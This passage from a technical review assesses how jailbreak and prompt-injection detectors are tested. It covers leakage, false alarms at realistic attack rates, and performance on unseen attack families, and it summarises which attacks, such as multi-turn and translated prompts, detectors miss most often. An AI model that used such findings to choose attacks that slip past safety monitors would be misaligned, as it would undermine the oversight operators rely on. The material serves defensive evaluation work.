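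A new dataset may still contain familiar attacks. Fomin's probes caught 71% of the requests in AdvBench or HarmBench when only that set was left out of training, but 45% when both were. The two sets are similar, so training on one had helped the probes detect requests in the other. Removing two jailbreak datasets together made almost no difference (70.8% and 69.8%), but several mixed datasets that also contain jailbreaks seem to have stayed in the training data.

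*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removes duplicates within and across datasets but has the same weakness. Its "out-of-distribution" attacks include JailbreakChat and a set of "DAN" prompts, a well-known kind of handwritten role-play. The training data include the Jailbreak Prompts set, which probably contains similar role-plays, and both of the optimisation-based attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. A good score on the out-of-distribution attacks would therefore show that a detector can handle a new collection of prompts, but not necessarily a new family of attacks.

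The benign prompts need to be new as well, or the test can't show how often the detector would flag unfamiliar harmless text. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) held out one attack source and one benign source at the same time. A linear classifier on the hidden states of four guard models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on attacks and on benign prompts) of 77% to 84% on direct attacks. That is much lower than the near-perfect scores common on random splits.

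### Leakage through thresholds and design choices

Leakage occurs when information about the test influences the detector beforehand. It can happen even if no test prompt is in the training data, for example when a researcher looks at the attack scores before choosing the threshold. Narendra avoided this by leaving the classifier's threshold at its default value of 0. An operator who needs a particular false-positive rate can set the threshold on benign prompts that are not part of the test.

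Design choices can also leak information. In Fomin's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the last layer classified 63% of one held-out dataset correctly, while a probe on layer 19 classified only 7% correctly. On HarmBench, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% when the probe used the hidden state of a token a few positions later. No combination of layer and token was best for every dataset, so choosing one after seeing the test results can raise the reported accuracy a lot. Fomin used the last layer for the main Llama results even though another layer did slightly better. But for the other models, Fomin picked the layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so those results are probably a little too high.

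Narendra set aside one attack source and one benign source for the final test and used only the remaining sources to choose the layer. From these, Narendra held out another such pair, trained on the rest and recorded how well each layer did. Repeating this for every possible pair shows which layer works best on unfamiliar sources.

This procedure can pick a different layer for each final test, but a working system needs a single one. Narendra therefore averaged the inner results over all the final tests and used the same layer throughout. Strictly speaking, this step leaks information, though Narendra describes it too as free of leakage. A source held out of one final test is part of the training data for others, so it affects the average. The effect is probably small, since the leak can only influence a choice among a few layers.

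This problem is more serious in ALERT, because its developers chose its features after examining jailbreak prompts made with AutoDAN, one of the attacks in the final test.

### Near-duplicate templates

Removing exact copies misses near-duplicates, such as two prompts with the same template and different payloads. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used a stricter rule. It dropped a test prompt if more than half of the prompt's tokens fell in eight-token sequences shared with a single training prompt. If any prompt with a given handwritten template failed this check, the paper dropped every prompt with that template, which removed 18 of 114 templates. The paper studied language models, but the rule also suits detectors.

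Even this rule misses reworded templates, which Narendra looked for by comparing the prompts' embeddings. AdvBench shared few 13-word sequences with the other attack sources, but about 15% of its requests had a close paraphrase in those sources, as did about 10% of HarmBench's. Narendra excluded both datasets.

Translation can hide duplicates from word matching. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard model, reports that 27.1% of a Russian set of prompt injections overlapped with the model's training data. The same check found only 0.07% overlap for an English version of the set.

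Exact copies of training prompts in a test set don't always inflate a score. The same developers found that 21.3% of the prompts in another test set overlapped with their training data. When they removed the 199 exact copies, the guard model's F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. About 200 near copies remained, so this result doesn't show whether those inflated the score.

### Harmless requests in jailbreak templates

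Harmless requests in jailbreak templates serve as a control because they show whether a detector reacts to the template or to the request inside it. For example, a template written as letters to a retired detective could contain a question about when a novel came out.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) includes this control for a detector trained, much like ALERT, on plain harmful requests. The detector flagged every harmful request in a jailbreak template, but it also flagged 78% of harmless, sensitive-sounding requests in the same template. Without the control, the first result would have looked like perfect zero-shot detection. Once harmless requests in the template were added to the training data, the detector flagged none of the harmless requests in the template and still caught all the harmful ones. The retrained detector is no longer fully zero-shot, because it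 has trained on the template, and the result doesn't show how it would handle a different one.

For every attack family, a test needs controls, which are harmless prompts disguised in the same way. Researchers can encrypt harmless requests to match a cipher attack, or add the same suffixes to harmless questions to match a suffix attack. Attacks that rewrite the whole request are harder to match. *WildTeaming at Scale* used GPT-4 and Mixtral to write such controls for WildJailbreak. Chat models sometimes refuse these prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused them in 17.5% of attempts, so a detector that looks for signs of refusal inside the model may well flag some of them too.

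XSTest can't replace this control because its harmless questions contain dangerous-sounding words but no jailbreak templates. Arbiter, the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), flagged 4.8% of them. That suggests words like "kill" rarely mislead it, but it might still flag a harmless question inside a role-play.

Researchers don't always agree on which prompts should be labelled as jailbreaks. *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticises WildGuardTest, a standard test set, for giving that label to a prompt about translating a historical novel. The prompt includes instructions to play a renowned linguist and override all previous requests, but the task itself is harmless. An operator who worries about users overriding instructions might want to flag it anyway. But if the aim is to detect harmful requests, detectors can score better on a test with such labels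 by reacting to the template.

### How many false alarms for each attack?

Most test sets contain roughly as many attacks as benign prompts, or at least far more attacks than real traffic does. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches every one. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are benign:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | False alarms per attack | Share of flags that are attacks |
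| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 7,992 | 80 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 999 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 50% |

The first row is close to ALERT's average over its three models. In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks,

false alarms per attack caught = FPR × (1 − π) / (TPR × π)

A detector that misses half the attacks therefore causes twice as many false alarms for each one it catches.

The share of prompts that are attacks varies between services and has rarely been measured. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled prompts sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna and found that 1.75% were jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, or 0.27%. They checked by hand only the prompts that had drawn a toxic answer from a Mistral model, so they would have missed jailbreaks that failed. A detector with a false-positive rate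 of 1% would raise 0.6 false alarms per attack at the ToxicChat share and 3.6 at the WildChat share. A public demonstration probably attracts more people who want to test its limits than a shop's customer service chatbot does, so 1 attack in 1,000 prompts is a reasonable guess for an ordinary service.

In other fields too, when attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a case where 1 interaction in 1,000 is an attack and the defence catches 90% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only 8.3% of its interventions are against real attacks. At 0.1%, 47.4% are. AUROC doesn't show this effect because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*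 (2022) argues that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the false-positive rate has to be. Among the results for competing detectors that *Gate AI* collected, F1 and recall were reported most often and the false-positive rate least often.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate takes many benign prompts. In a test with 500 benign prompts, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag none of them about 61% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% would also flag none about 8% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

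### Thresholds on real user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how detectors perform when false alarms must be rare. They compared four detectors that use the protected model's internals (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) with a perplexity filter. The protected models were Llama-2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

The attacks came from twelve families. SAA and nanoGCG add suffixes to the request, another attack translates it into Zulu, and DrAttack splits it into parts. AutoDAN evolves templates, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to refine the prompt. Three versions of PAP rephrase the request persuasively. The last two are jailbreaks collected from users and the JailJudge set.

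Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 tidy instructions from Dolly. They then measured the false-positive rate on ToxicChat's real user prompts:

| Detector | Lowest rate on the four models | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 30.4% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% | 19.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 12.2% | 17.4% |
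| HiddenDetect | 2.6% | 9.8% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little, so hidden attacks in the benign data don't explain the high rates. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain them either, because when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate stayed lower than with Dolly.

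For MTK and the probe, part of the cause is that some of their benign reference or training prompts also come from Dolly. These detectors therefore score other Dolly prompts as especially normal, and a threshold calibrated on those prompts is too low for real users. This is leakage on the benign side, because the calibration prompts, though new, came from a source the detectors had already used. GradSafe and the perplexity filter have no Dolly references and still exceeded the target, so the difference between tidy instructions and real messages also matters.

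Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then caught fewer attacks. On Mistral, GradSafe's average TPR fell from 75% to 35%. On Llama-2, MTK caught 93% of the nanoGCG prompts with the Dolly threshold, close to its developers' own result, but only 43% with the ToxicChat threshold. However, there were only 42 nanoGCG prompts for Llama-2.

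### High AUROC with few attacks caught

An average TPR can also hide a family that the detector misses almost completely. The table shows MTK's TPR on five of the families, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ToxicChat prompts and the AUROC in brackets:

| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAA | 11.4% (0.942) | 0.2% (0.918) | 100% (0.981) | 2.6% (0.850) |
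| Zulu | 3.4% (0.902) | 75.2% (0.975) | 68.8% (0.958) | 10.8% (0.866) |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% (0.969) | 95.6% (0.984) | 10.8% (0.925) | 74.4% (0.961) |
| DrAttack | 58.4% (0.922) | 86.2% (0.960) | 12.4% (0.928) | 78.8% (0.957) |
| PAIR | 76.8% (0.936) | 82.8% (0.956) | 90.6% (0.977) | 72.6% (0.939) |

On Llama 3, MTK ranked SAA prompts above benign ones 91.8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.918) but detected only 1 of the 500. This can happen when the attack scores lie close together just below the threshold, as in the earlier example of a new attack family. If the attack and benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would correspond to a TPR of about 63%.

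Some detection failures have causes other than the disguise. Removing SAA's suffix restored MTK's detection on the two Llama models, but MTK still caught only 6.7% of the requests on Vicuna. There it was missing plain harmful requests, which should be the easiest to detect.

The problem isn't limited to MTK. Of the 16 combinations of an internal detector and a model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, 9 still did, and in 8 of those the missed families included the Zulu translations.

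In other cases, the detector ranked prompts wrongly. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, so it usually scored the attack as less suspicious than a benign prompt. A threshold that caught most of these attacks would also flag most benign prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds to flag 1% of real user prompts. The table gives the average TPR over the twelve families at the 5% target, followed by the 1% target:

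| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 57.0%, 12.5% | 74.2%, 17.4% | 60.8%, 16.0% | 55.4%, 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 69.7%, 22.0% | 64.6%, 20.0% | 35.0%, 17.8% | 41.0%, 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 48.8%, 7.9% | 8.5%, 1.2% | 9.4%, 0.8% | 52.9%, 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 70.5%, 36.3% | 68.3%, 41.6% | 50.6%, 28.6% | 40.3%, 18.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 25.2%, 17.1% | 23.3%, 16.0% | 21.3%, 12.3% | 12.1%, 8.5% |

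At a target false-positive rate of 1%, the best internal detector caught 41.6% of attacks on average. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack and the false-positive rate were exactly 1%, the detector would raise 24 false alarms for each attack it caught. The measured false-positive rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, but these are rough estimates because they are based on only 2 to 10 false alarms among 500 benign test prompts.

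AUROC can also understate a detector's usefulness. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter had a mean AUROC of 0.574, compared with MTK's 0.935, yet it caught more attacks at the 1% target. It caught every SAA prompt on three of the models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. On Llama 3, the probe caught no SAA prompts, so flagging every prompt that either the probe or the perplexity filter flagged would raise the average TPR from 41.6% to at least 49.9%. The false-positive rate could also rise, up to the sum of the two detectors' rates. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise treat perplexity as a supplement to the internal detectors.

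### How reference prompts change the result

Swapping 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts for prompts in SAA's format affects other attacks as well as SAA. The table compares this with the control, a swap for ordinary harmful requests. Each cell gives the TPR for SAA, followed by the average TPR for the other eleven families, both averaged over three reference sets:

| Reference prompts | Llama-2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
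| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary requests added | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| SAA-format prompts added | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the SAA-format prompts raised detection of SAA to 100% and lowered detection of the other attack families by about 6 to 7 points. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of SAA and cut detection of the other families from 47% to below 10%. On Llama-2, detection of the other families also fell by about 5 points, but it fell just as much in the control with ordinary requests, so the SAA format wasn't the cause.

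Random variation in the reference set can also change the results. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 50 random seeds, which affect the reference prompts, the sampled attacks and the trees that MTK uses for scoring. On Mistral, MTK's TPR for SAA varied from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30%, and changing only the reference prompts produced the same range. The 100% in the table of attack families comes from the seed that MTK's developers chose. Their seeds ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but they recommend reporting results for several reference sets.

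A few faulty prompts can also shift the scores. Three misformatted prompts in the Llama-2 reference set often ranked close to SAA prompts, and reference sets with more such prompts tended to give a higher AUROC for SAA. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC. The misformatted prompts had little effect on the low TPR at the 5% target.

### Limits of these results

Tehabsim and colleagues point out that ToxicChat and WildChat don't represent every service, and that an automatic classifier produced WildChat's benign labels. They demonstrated the effect of the formatting errors only on Llama-2. They combined SAA's suffixes with new requests without optimising the suffixes again, so the attack may have been weaker than a fresh one. They adapted GradSafe to three models it wasn't designed for and HiddenDetect to all four, and they warn against reading the comparison as a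 ranking of detectors. Three of the families had fewer than 50 prompts, and the smallest had 19.

Their uncertainty estimates account for the choice of prompts within the twelve attack families, but not for how a detector would perform on a new family. They also tested only published attacks, which are an easier test than prompts that attackers optimise against a particular detector.

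## How well do detectors do on attack families they have not seen?

Most detectors do much worse on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones, and the gap varies by attack. Released guard models usually catch random suffixes and handwritten templates. They miss more of the requests split into parts, and most of those translated into Bengali or spread over a conversation. One study reports near-perfect detection of held-out families, but all its attacks had the same aim.

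### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In Fomin's test with one dataset at a time left out of training, the overall AUROC of 0.912 covers very different results. The table gives the share of each left-out dataset that the probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, along with a partial repeat on a larger model:

| Dataset left out | Contents | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
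| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 90.8% | 98.5% |
| HarmBench | Plain harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% | 51.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% | 77.5% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 94.6% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in the output of tools | 98.9% | 64.8% |
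| BIPIA | Instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 42.1% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 71.4% | 61.5% |

WildJailbreak and BIPIA contain a few benign prompts. The other six contain only attacks, so for them the figures are detection rates.

Among the jailbreaks and harmful requests, results differ most between AdvBench and HarmBench, neither of which uses jailbreak templates. A prompt can therefore be unfamiliar to a detector because of its subject or phrasing, even without a disguise. A good result on one protected model is also weak evidence about another. The probe on the larger model did better on all the jailbreaks and harmful requests but worse on all three sets of planted instructions. A probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks on Qwen 3.5 2B but all of them on Gemma 3 27B.

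Unfamiliar benign text also causes false alarms. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe flagged 6.8% of the prompts in the five wholly benign datasets. Almost two thirds of these false alarms came from one dataset, a collection of business emails from Enron. The probe flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when its training data contained none, but only 0.8% of new ones when its training data included other Enron emails.

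The best threshold also varied from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. An operator facing a new attack family cannot know which threshold to use.

### Harm without a template, and templates without harm

Fomin also compared the probe with released detectors, setting its threshold to match the false-positive rate of each one. The jailbreak prompts in this comparison come from WildJailbreak and Yanismiraoui, and the plain requests from AdvBench and HarmBench:

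| Detector | False-positive rate | Plain harmful requests caught | Jailbreak prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% |

The probe's advantage on jailbreaks depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it caught fewer than half as many jailbreaks as PromptGuard 2. The comparison is uneven because the test datasets were withheld only from the probe. Meta may have trained its guard models on some of the same public prompts.

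Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the plain harmful requests but missed about 70% of the jailbreak prompts. ProtectAIv2 caught none of the plain harmful requests but 73.6% of the jailbreak prompts, with a false-positive rate of 4.2%. It is a guard model for prompt injection, so it checks for attempts to manipulate a model and ignores what the user wants. Either detector could score well or badly on "unseen attacks", depending on how many of the attacks use a template.

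A prompted judge has no training examples to withhold, but its detection rate depends heavily on its instructions. On attacks that planted instructions in other text, four versions of the judge's prompt gave detection rates from 11% to 93%. The version that caught 93% told the judge to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts. A developer who picked the best wording after seeing these results would be tuning the judge on the test data.

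### Newly written prompts

Public jailbreaks may have ended up in a guard model's training data, so *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on both public prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, but 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public scores are too high because the models had trained on the benchmarks.

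The new set also has a higher share of harmful prompts (135 of 145) than the public set (about 60%). A guard model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a 31-point drop caused by the higher share of harmful prompts rather than by unseen attacks.

This can't explain the whole drop for Qwen3Guard. An accuracy of 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts means 117 errors. Even if all of them were missed attacks, the model caught at least 85% of the 800 harmful ones. On the new prompts it gave 49 correct verdicts, so it caught at most 36% of the harmful ones. The fall in detection was therefore at least 49 points. (The sources in Young's table add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, but using the larger number barely changes this bound.)

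The new prompts also cover different subjects. Of these prompts, 47 present a request as research and 28 involve corporate espionage. Smaller groups cover social engineering, mental health crises and borderline policy cases. The labellers agreed closely with each other, but their labels may not match a guard model's policy. A model with no rule against corporate espionage would pass such a request regardless of phrasing. Putting the public benchmark's harmful requests into new framings would have isolated the effect of an unfamiliar disguise.

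Young recommends judging guard models mainly by the gap between the two scores, but an operator would learn more from the detection rate on new attacks alongside the false-positive rate. A model can have a small gap because it does poorly on both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had a gap of only 6.5 points, but its overall accuracy was below 80%, and it sometimes wrote harmful content instead of giving a verdict.

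The Llama Guard models in the same test caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful prompts, whereas Llama Guard 3 8B caught 97.4% of plain requests in Fomin's test. But three quarters of Young's harmful prompts were public jailbreaks, and Fomin also found a low detection rate on jailbreaks. Some of the remaining difference may come from Young's set-up, which gave each model a system prompt and used fixed rules to interpret its reply.

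### Do prototypes transfer better than a classifier?

Qiu and Li tested whether a simpler decision rule would cope better with a change of dataset. Their method uses a fine-tuned text encoder and judges a prompt by its distance to harmful and benign prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of training examples. The score is

p(harmful) = exp(−d_h/T) / [exp(−d_h/T) + exp(−d_b/T)]

where d_h is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype, d_b is the distance to the nearest benign one, and T controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. With distances of 0.2 and 0.5 and T set to 0.3, the score is 0.73.

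For comparison, they trained logistic regression on the same encoder's output. They used four datasets: WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, which mix plain prompts with disguised ones; BeaverTails, which has labelled question-answer pairs; and TomGibbs, in which attacks replace words according to a cipher. They took the training data and thresholds from one dataset at a time and tested on the other three, which gave 12 transfers.

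The prototypes were more accurate than the classifier in eight of the twelve transfers, and their average accuracy was 71.9%, against 70.3% for the classifier. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some prompts, which raises both averages. The prototypes scored 91% to 92% in the two transfers between those datasets and averaged 68% in the other ten.

Almost all of the lead comes from one source:

| Source dataset | Average lead of the prototypes over three targets |
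| --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix | −0.1 points |
| WildJailbreak | +1.4 points |
| BeaverTails | −0.6 points |
| TomGibbs | +5.7 points |

After training on TomGibbs, the classifier flagged 72% to 91% of the benign prompts in the other datasets, while the prototypes flagged 35% to 42%. The two methods ranked prompts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 for the classifier and 0.65 to 0.71 for the prototypes, so the prototypes' advantage in these transfers came mostly from a better-placed threshold. TomGibbs is also by far the smallest of the four datasets, so the result may be due as much to scarce training data as to the use of prototypes.

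Neither method was accurate enough for general use. Averaged over the 12 transfers, the prototypes flagged 32.6% of benign prompts and missed 26.1% of harmful ones. The classifier flagged 47.3% and missed 16.7%.

Fomin found the reverse ranking. A detector with one prototype per class averaged 76.0% accuracy on left-out datasets, 5.8 points below logistic regression. The detector measured distances between hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning the model, so the two prototype methods differ.

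In both studies, prototypes produced fewer false alarms and more misses than the classifier. Fomin's per-dataset figures imply that the prototypes flagged 3.1% of the prompts in the benign datasets, compared with 6.8% for the classifier. But the prototypes detected only 34% of the attacks in LLMail, compared with the classifier's 71%, and 37% of the multilingual jailbreaks, compared with 56%. The studies' headline results differ because Qiu and Li's classifier raised so many false alarms that cutting them improved accuracy, while Fomin's raised few, so the extra misses mattered more.

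Qiu and Li also report that their method beat Llama Guard 3 8B on all four datasets, by 0.17 to 0.31 in AUROC. In that comparison they had adapted the encoder to each dataset, whereas Llama Guard had no such help. Their transfer results allow a fairer comparison. The following averages leave out the two transfers with shared prompts:

| Target dataset | Prototypes trained on other datasets | Llama Guard 3 8B |
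| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuardMix | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| BeaverTails | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| TomGibbs | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Without training data from the target, the prototypes lead on two datasets and trail on two.

### A near-perfect result on held-out families

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the highest score in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. They built their detector, AdvGuard, to stop users from extracting a system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a chatbot. They left one attack family out of training at a time. Average recall on the omitted families was 99.98%, with no false positives.

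AdvGuard looks at a series of messages. Suppose a reader wants the instructions that the publisher wrote for the crime-novel chatbot. He asks which guidelines it follows, then how they are worded, then whether it can repeat the first sentence. Each question could be innocent, but together they show what he is after. AdvGuard detects such a series in three steps:

1. A small language model scores each message by itself and blocks obvious attempts.
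2. A message that passes joins a graph of the session. AdvGuard links it to the most similar earlier message if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. A statistical filter picks out groups of messages with unusually strong links, and a neural network classifies the pattern of links in each group.

In the last step, the network receives the strength of the links and how they connect, rather than particular words. A new extraction method can therefore produce a familiar pattern if it also involves asking for the same thing repeatedly. This probably explains much of the high score, because the attack families differ in how they search for a working question but are all used to extract the same hidden text.

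Jailbreaks have no common target. One attacker may ask for help making a weapon and another for fake news, and a single message may be enough to succeed. Nayan and colleagues state that AdvGuard does not try to detect jailbreaks in general.

The held-out test may also have been easier than the other tests. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary messages, recall ranged from 91.14% to 100%, and the false-positive rate reached 3.4%. Unseen families should be harder to detect, so the better score on the held-out test suggests that the benign messages or the length of the attacks made a difference. The first-step model was also trained on a broad range of extraction attempts, so a strict test would have to remove the held-out family from that data as well.

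AdvGuard did hold up against attackers that could react to it. Nayan and colleagues used it to protect chatbots from PLeak and LeakAgent, two automated methods that revise their questions after each reply. At most 1% of attempts recovered a prompt exactly, and at most 9% recovered part of one.

Similarity between old and new attacks also helped the detectors that recognised left-out types of privilege escalation and the later templates of 2023.

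### Which families are hardest to detect?

For their survey of jailbreak defences, Wang and colleagues ran released detectors against nine attacks on Llama 3 8B. They did not hold out any family, and the detectors' training data differ, so some of these attacks were new to one detector and familiar to another. The results still show which attacks current detectors tend to miss. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught by six detectors that check prompts, with the attacks in order of the median:

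| Attack | PromptGuard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | SelfDefend | Gradient Cuff | GradSafe | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 58 | 98 | 99 | 87 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 100 | 97 | 99 | 72 | 94 | 40 | 95 |
| GCG suffixes | 92 | 98 | 100 | 93 | 86 | 23 | 93 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 100 | 98 | 87 | 52 | 42 | 93 |
| TAP | 6 | 94 | 93 | 82 | 91 | 42 | 87 |
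| DrAttack | 6 | 50 | 64 | 87 | 87 | 58 | 61 |
| Requests in Bengali | 0 | 20 | 65 | 42 | 85 | 8 | 31 |
| ActorAttack | 1 | 24 | 26 | 23 | 35 | 14 | 24 |
| X-Teaming | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 29 | 1 | 3 |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner are language models trained to recognise harmful content, and GuardReasoner reasons step by step before giving its verdict. The version of SelfDefend shown here prompts a language model to identify what the user really wants. Among the attacks, LLM-Fuzzer alters handwritten templates, while ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread a request over several turns.

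The detectors have different false-positive rates, so the columns are harder to compare than the rows. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of OR-Bench's sensitive-sounding but harmless prompts, while PromptGuard seems to have flagged only about 2%.

PromptGuard is a good example of a detector that relies on known templates. It caught every handwritten jailbreak and every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, which generates variations on handwritten jailbreaks. But it caught only 6% of TAP's prompts, which a language model writes from scratch, and none of the requests in Bengali.

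How well detectors catch random suffixes depends on the suffix. Most of the detectors in this table caught GCG, but another suffix attack, SAA, got past nearly every detector that used Llama 3 8B's internals in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. Results for perplexity filters also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that such a filter did best against GCG, but Wang and colleagues' version caught only 38% of GCG prompts and none from other attacks. They had set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, so one oddly worded request could make the filter very lenient.

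Evidence on fluent persuasion is mixed. Four of the six detectors caught at least 82% of TAP's prompts, even though TAP can revise its prompts based on the guarded model's replies. In Young's test, detection rates ranged from 3% to 50% across the categories of new prompts, most of which use a professional or academic pretext. The requests inside the prompts could explain the difference. TAP disguised JailbreakBench requests, which are plainly harmful once a detector finds them, but a request for help spying on a competitor may look like ordinary business even without a disguise.

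SelfDefend caught 41% of prompts from DrAttack, which splits up the request, when its judge was instructed to look for harmful passages directly, and 87% when the judge was instructed to work out the user's intention first. For the requests in Bengali, the same change raised detection from 25% to 42%. Working out the intention first seems to help most when the judge has to piece together a request that the attack has split up.

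Detectors had trouble with translated prompts in every comparison that included them. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, Zulu prompts were among the families that detectors missed most often, although results varied greatly with the protected model. Gradient Cuff was an exception, detecting 85% of Bengali prompts, because it counts refusals as detections and Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer to only 4% of those prompts.

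Wang and colleagues did not test ciphers. Other results suggest that encoded prompts are easy to flag but hard to distinguish from harmless ones. ALERT caught nearly all the CodeChameleon prompts, but its test included no harmless encoded prompts. Qiu and Li's prototype method, trained on WildGuardMix and tested on TomGibbs, caught 89% of the word-substitution attacks but also flagged 42% of the harmless controls. Some of those controls use harmful words for innocent purposes, so their vocabulary may have contributed to the false alarms, along with their unusual form.

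Multi-turn attacks were the hardest to detect, since no single message has to contain the whole request. Even when WildGuard or GuardReasoner checked each exchange, including the answer, X-Teaming got a harmful answer 95% of the time. Training on the same kind of conversation can help. After training on TomGibbs conversations, Qiu and Li's detector missed 4% of the harmful ones when it read all of the user's messages so far, but it also flagged 22% of the benign ones. An earlier version of the detector had flagged every conversation.

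The attacks that detectors miss most often are not always the most dangerous. Wang and colleagues also measured how often each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B with no detector:

| Attack | Harmful answers without a detector | Median detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in Bengali | 4% | 31% |
| DrAttack | 10% | 61% |
| ActorAttack | 23% | 24% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 93% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 3% |

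Poor detection of Bengali requests does little harm with this model, because its safety training stops most of them or it fails to give a useful answer. Poor detection of X-Teaming is much more serious, since the model doesn't stop those attacks either. These gaps could rank differently for another model. Vicuna 13B was far easier to jailbreak with almost every attack, so it would depend more on the detector.

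## How can a defender keep up with new attacks?

Every released detector misses some attack families, so operators must choose between continuing to look for a better detector and planning to repair the one they have. According to an argument published in 2026, no fixed detector can ever be enough. If that is right, defenders need ways to notice new attacks after deployment and update the detector before those attacks spread.

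### Could one fixed detector be enough?

Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, May–June 2026) that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

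The preprint, Vassilev (2025), sets out three assumptions:

- A user can send any string of text, however long.
- A policy marks a set of prompts, Γ, as unacceptable. This set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding a harmless sentence that the model ignores.
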